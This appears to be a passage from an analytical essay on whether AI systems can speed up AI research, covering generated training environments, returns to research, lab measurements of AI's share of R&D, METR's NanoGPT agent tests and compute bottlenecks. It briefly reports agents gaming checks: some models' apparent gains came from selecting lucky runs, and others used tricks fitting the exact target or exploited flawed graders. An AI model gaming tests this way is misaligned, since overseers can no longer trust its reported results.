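Suppose the original model succeeds on 10% of the plans, the directly trained copy on 40% and a copy trained on other work on 25%. Transfer is then (25 − 10) / (40 − 10), or 0.5. If transfer rose steadily as the lab added kinds of environment, varied training would be producing general skill. If it stayed near zero even with 1,000 kinds of environment, Patel's reading would look much stronger.

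The experts should grade the plans without knowing which copy wrote them, and the lab should keep anything resembling launch planning out of the other copies' training. The lab should also give each copy software tasks with and without the ability to run tests, to measure how much the copy's skill depends on checking its own work. Repeating the experiment with several generations of models would show whether transfer was improving.

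To measure whether the gap is closing, researchers would need checkable and messy tasks from the same professions, with human working times for both, and would have to keep the tasks and graders fixed while testing each new model. If the time horizon on messy tasks doubled every three months while the horizon on checkable tasks doubled every four, the gap would be closing, even if the horizon on messy tasks was still much shorter.

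## Whether AI systems can produce the next improvements themselves

Labs rely on experts to write training tasks and researchers to devise training methods, and hiring speeds up this work only gradually. If AI systems could do the work well, each model would help produce the next, and progress could exceed its trend.

AI systems could produce the next improvements through either of two feedback loops. In the narrower loop, models build the environments and data that train later models. In the broader loop, they do AI research generally, including inventing algorithms, running experiments and fixing the software that training depends on. The narrower loop could become possible well before the broader one, because a model might be able to write good training tasks long before it could decide what a lab should investigate.

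### How models build training environments

A lab that wants thousands more bug-fixing tasks can have a model take a working program, add a bug, and write an instruction and some tests. Breaking a program is easier than repairing it, and the lab still has the original, so it knows a solution exists even if no current model can find it. A task that a model invents from scratch may have no solution.

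A second model, often a stronger one, then tries to solve the task. If it succeeds, the environment works and the instruction contains enough information. Next the lab checks the grader by running it on a correct solution, which should pass, and on some wrong ones, such as the program with its bug unfixed, which should fail. Finally, the model in training attempts each task several times, and the lab keeps the tasks it solves only some of the time.

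Most generated tasks may be unusable. Suppose a lab generates 1,000 tasks at $5 each, including the cost of testing them. If 700 run properly, 400 of those are solvable, 300 of those have sound graders, and 120 of those are of useful difficulty, each usable task costs $5,000 / 120, or about $42. The cheapest tasks from outside suppliers usually cost about $200.

The checks are weaker than they look when one model writes the instruction, the solution and the tests. It may make the same mistake about how a program should behave in all three, and the solution will still pass the tests. Selecting for difficulty can also favour tasks with bad graders, because an almost impossible task looks moderately hard if a few rollouts pass by exploiting a flaw in the grader.

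The gains in 2026 papers are mostly modest. For example, SCALER's generated environments helped a small model only slightly more than ordinary mathematics problems did. A feedback loop would also require the improved model to build better environments than the old one did, and the gains to persist over successive rounds.

### Gradual growth or a threshold

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Ryan Greenblatt sees no particular reason to expect the sudden improvement that some people predict once models can build high-quality environments alone. Models can help people build mediocre environments well before they can do the whole job, and he thought they were probably already doing so in 2025. Labs would therefore benefit gradually.

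This argument has a gap, because a gradual rise in the share of work that AI does can still produce a steep rise in output. If AI takes over half the work of building new kinds of environments, the same staff can build twice as many. At 90% they can build 10 times as many, and at 99% 100 times as many, so the last few percentage points matter most. But the lab still has to pay for the compute to train on each task, so 100 times as many environments would not mean 100 times as much learning.

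Greenblatt guessed that engineers take a few days to build a good new class of environments, so a model would need an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours to build one mostly alone. He expected models to reach that in perhaps three years. His forecasts at the time implied that horizons would double about every six months. If they double every four months instead, the same growth would take about two years, moving the date up to autumn 2027.

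It could come even sooner, since much of the work is writing software that a program can test. He later estimated that models' time horizons on such software were about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. But whether a task teaches anything useful is much harder to check.

He accepted that the loop could in principle accelerate progress, but didn't expect it to change the overall pace much. A reader thought he understated its importance, since models that build their own training material are a plausible route to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep building better AI systems. Nobody has published a measurement that would settle the disagreement, such as how much a lab's environments improved when a better model built them.

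### When research speeds itself up

Forecasters often describe the broader loop with one number, r, the returns to research:

software efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r, which is about 2.3 when r is 1.2 and 1.7 when r is 0.8.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so they put in twice as much effort per month. But ideas get harder to find, and each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. Therefore

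length of next doubling / length of last doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2

At r = 1.2 this is 1.78 / 2, or 0.89, so each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. At r = 0.8 it is 2.38 / 2, or 1.19, so each doubling takes about 19% more time.

| r | Effort needed, compared with the previous doubling | Change in doubling time | Time for 10 doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38× | 19% longer | 12.3 years |
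| 1.0 | 2× | None | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78× | 11% shorter | 3.1 years |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient, so whether r is above or below 1 matters a great deal over several years, but it hardly matters over one year. The first two doublings take 11.3 months at r = 1.2 and 13.1 months at r = 0.8, a difference too small for anyone to detect by measuring software progress. Whatever r is, a near-term jump would have to come from AI adding a lot of research effort in a short time.

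### How uncertain r is

The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest to train a small model as fast as possible, shows how hard r is to estimate even when every improvement is public. METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors and had an AI model estimate the hours behind each record. It put the total human effort at about 1,650 hours, or $250,000 at $150 an hour. About $50,000 of that came before the 19th record. Between then and the 82nd, training time fell by 57%, which is a 2.3-fold gain in efficiency, while cumulative effort rose 5-fold:

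r = log 2.3 / log 5 ≈ 0.5

But the contestants were drawing on years of earlier research. Suppose that research adds $1 million to both totals. Cumulative effort then rises only from $1.05 million to $1.25 million, or 1.19-fold:

r = log 2.3 / log 1.19 ≈ 4.8

A defensible change in what counts as effort thus moves r from well below 1 to far above it.

METR also found that a 1% gain took about 16 hours of work throughout this period. In the standard economic model, this would mean that ideas weren't getting harder to find, though METR doubts that the pattern would last over a wider range. The estimates of hours are also uncertain. One contributor remembered spending 40 hours on a record for which the AI judge estimated about 7. An original change took roughly eight times as much effort per 1% as one that contestants copied from elsewhere, so the result depends on how much of the copied work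 is counted.

Estimating r for a leading lab is even harder. Outsiders would need a history of both its research effort and its software efficiency, and estimates of efficiency gains alone range from about 3-fold to 10-fold or more a year.

### What the labs measured in 2026

Anthropic has tried to estimate how much of its research and development is done by AI. The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes the method. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and organised them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy rated how far AI had automated it, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

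By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means roughly that Claude does most of a task from broad instructions while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

The 26% figure may be unreliable because Claude was rating Claude. Even if accurate, it would be a poor measure of speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, the whole would go 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because supervision takes time. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

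OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, its researchers' agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, whereas before June they had worked less than people did. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices.

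Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that OpenAI's median researcher generated over 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, doubling about every five weeks. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found that the value of researchers' coding-agent use had recently grown at a similar pace. Research has not been doubling in speed every month, so most of this growth must be going into lower-value work or work held up by other steps in the research process.

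Success rates are more informative than usage. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that in OpenAI's November results, agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but failed at 75% of complex tasks that involved code for running models. An agent with a 46% chance of completing each task would finish a project of four consecutive tasks alone less than 5% of the time (0.46⁴ ≈ 0.045).

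People still direct much of the agents' work. According to OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the six months to July needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning remained a tiny part of researchers' use of agents. Staff reported that agents were particularly good at troubleshooting the company's research software. Attendance fell at the help sessions several teams held for researchers, and one team stopped its sessions to work on other improvements.

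### From more code to faster progress

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

In a note for METR (2026), the researcher Thomas Kwa tried to work out what 8 times as much code would mean for research if the code were as good as before. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that coding and other work can partly replace each other. A common economic formula then gives

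research speed-up = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa argues that the speed-up must be at least 2-fold under all the standard assumptions. If the non-coding half of the job were a strict bottleneck, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of useful code, because people would spend all their time on that half. The observed 8-fold rise would then be impossible.

The argument depends heavily on the code being worth as much as before, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. One reader said AI let their team test more product ideas at lower cost, but the team found good ones about as often as before. When code takes little effort to write, people write it for ideas they would previously have dismissed after a minute's thought. If only a quarter of Anthropic's extra output is as valuable as the old code, useful output has risen by a factor of 2.75 (1 + 7/4), and the same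 formula gives a speed-up of about 1.7.

Evidence from ordinary companies supports some caution. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output rose by less. With AI agents, code review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and had more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. AI labs may handle this better than most firms because they have more reason to automate review as well.

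People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are also smaller than the growth in code. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median answer was that AI had made participants 3 times as fast, but they reported that it had raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR gives reasons to doubt even the lower figures.

*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineers working 1.6 times as fast would make overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the research labour, that labour needs compute for experiments, and better algorithms are only one source of better models.

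### How much labour a doubling would take

METR's November assessment started with how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR staff spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Its estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other labs' models (Lorica, 2026).

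According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training fully on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". AI seems to have sped up Anthropic's progress mainly by making people much faster.

Cotra shows why doubling overall progress would require far more than doubling researchers' speed. Suppose better software normally accounts for half of all progress and growing training compute for the rest. If only software speeds up, it must improve 3 times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if that matters as much as labour, speeding up software by a given factor requires speeding up labour by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.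 Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she puts the required speed-up in labour at perhaps 10 times today.

Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12 times. But self-reports from AI users have often been inaccurate, and each step in Cotra's chain multiplies the uncertainty of the previous step.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this gives AI too much credit. If AI makes researchers faster, a lab has a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

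software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If experiment compute stays on its old path, tripling the pace of software progress takes 3^(1/0.55), or about 7.4, times as much labour. If experiment compute also rises to 3 times its old path, 3 times as much labour is enough, and compute accounts for 45% of the speed-up. AI's share is then 55% of METR's 80%, or about 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half.

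METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but a lab can use more compute for experiments without making its main training runs grow faster. Tadepalli's objection is therefore serious, and it implies that the next doubling may need many more chips as well as better models. AI could still have been important, since a lab might have had little use for the extra compute if AI hadn't sped up its researchers.

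Few people expected AI to contribute so much so soon. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The acceleration may also have begun to matter before the assessment. METR's evaluators thought it plausible, in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

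### What agents can find on their own

METR has also tested how much agents can improve an algorithm without human help. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress. Agents usually do better with a small budget because they find the easy improvements quickly, while people do better with a large one.

METR estimates that people need about $2,500 of work to speed up NanoGPT training by another 1%. If an agent finds a 1% gain for $500 and then nothing more, a person catches up with it at $2,500, which is the agent's expenditure horizon. Running the agent again wouldn't add another 1% if it can find only certain kinds of improvement and has already found them.

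METR gave six models up to $10,000 each and let them work for up to five days, starting from the contest's 78th record. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR re-ran their solutions, so the models had only been selecting lucky runs. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real gain of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Their expenditure horizons were $3,300 and $2,300, compared with $250,000 of human work on the whole contest.

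The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest came from tricks that fitted the exact target, such as stopping training as soon as one measurement happened to reach it. Most of what the agents tried was small adjustments to settings, which the maintainer called "fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried around 650 variants, but it also studied where the program was spending time and redesigned how it loads data. The maintainer thought this was the best of the agents' ideas.

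These dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon is $120 if a 1% gain costs people $1,000, and $14,400 if it costs $10,000. The agents also used their chips wastefully, and experiments made up 70 to 90% of most runs' costs, though METR thinks cheaper experiments wouldn't have changed the horizons much. Both companies have since released stronger models, which might do considerably better.

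The results are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic because METR measured only what agents did alone. An agent that runs out of ideas after a 1% gain could still save a person weeks of coding and testing. If newer agents did at least as well as people at every budget, their curve would never fall below the human one and the measure would no longer make sense. If that result held throughout frontier AI research, METR would consider it automated research by many definitions.

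### Compute for experiments

A lab could have unlimited AI researchers and still have too few chips to test their ideas. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling research labour with fixed experiment compute multiplies total effort by only 2^0.55, or 1.46. At r = 1.2, each doubling then takes 1.78 / 1.46, or 1.22, times as long as the one before, so research slows down. Research would speed up on a fixed stock of chips only if r were above 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8.

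That calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, because more efficient training also lets a lab run some experiments with less compute. The two NanoGPT contributors said they had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said that ideas were the bottleneck. But a NanoGPT run takes less than two minutes, and a small experiment may reveal almost nothing about an improvement whose benefit appears only at large scale, as the Transformer's largely did.

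Tom Davidson regards METR's findings as evidence against the strongest version of the compute argument. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he notes that extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without hitting a compute bottleneck, which some economists' models would have ruled out. He still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck somewhat later. METR foresaw no obvious bottleneck over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details. If Tadepalli is right that experiment compute grew along with labour, Davidson's evidence is weaker, because it doesn't show what extra labour achieves when compute is fixed.

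Davidson thinks the findings are strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected. He considers them only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, because that depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come faster.

### Working in parallel

Labs can run thousands of copies of a model, but many copies aren't equivalent to one very fast researcher. Cotra makes this distinction when explaining her tenfold figure. She means that each researcher gets through ten days of work in a day, not that each has become a team of ten, since ten people don't get ten times as much done per hour as one.

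Some steps in a research project have to wait for earlier results. If those steps take up a fifth of the project's time, and more copies of an agent can't shorten them, even unlimited agents could finish the project at most 5 times as fast. Copies may also duplicate one another's work, for example by all looking for the same easy improvements in NanoGPT. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-days per human day therefore doesn't mean that its research staff has effectively quadrupled.

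AI systems can also shorten some of the sequential steps. They write code faster than people, work through the night and can start analysing a result as soon as it arrives. They can't make a month-long training run finish sooner unless they improve the training itself or the lab gives the run more chips. Labs can pursue many projects at once, so a limit on the speed of each one matters less when there are many worthwhile projects.

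### Research judgement

Choosing those projects takes judgement, and AI systems still seem weak at it. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The agents in METR's NanoGPT runs generally took unambitious approaches, even with thousands of dollars to spend.

Neither observation measures judgement directly. OpenAI also wants to preserve human control, so it has a reason to leave such decisions to people however good the models are, and METR's agents started from an algorithm that people had already optimised heavily. A more direct test would have models choose the better of two research proposals and compare their choices with experts'. It would need many more than 100 pairs, because a model that guessed on 100 would often score anywhere between 40% and 60%.

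Weak judgement costs a lab more when experiments are expensive. Suppose 1 idea in 20 works. If each test costs $1,000, a lab that picks ideas at random pays $20,000 per success, and AI agents can make up for poor choices by trying everything. If each test costs $1 million, a success costs $20 million, and a researcher who doubles the hit rate saves $10 million per success. AI systems could therefore take over the search for small improvements that are cheap to test, while people still choose which ideas deserve a large training run.
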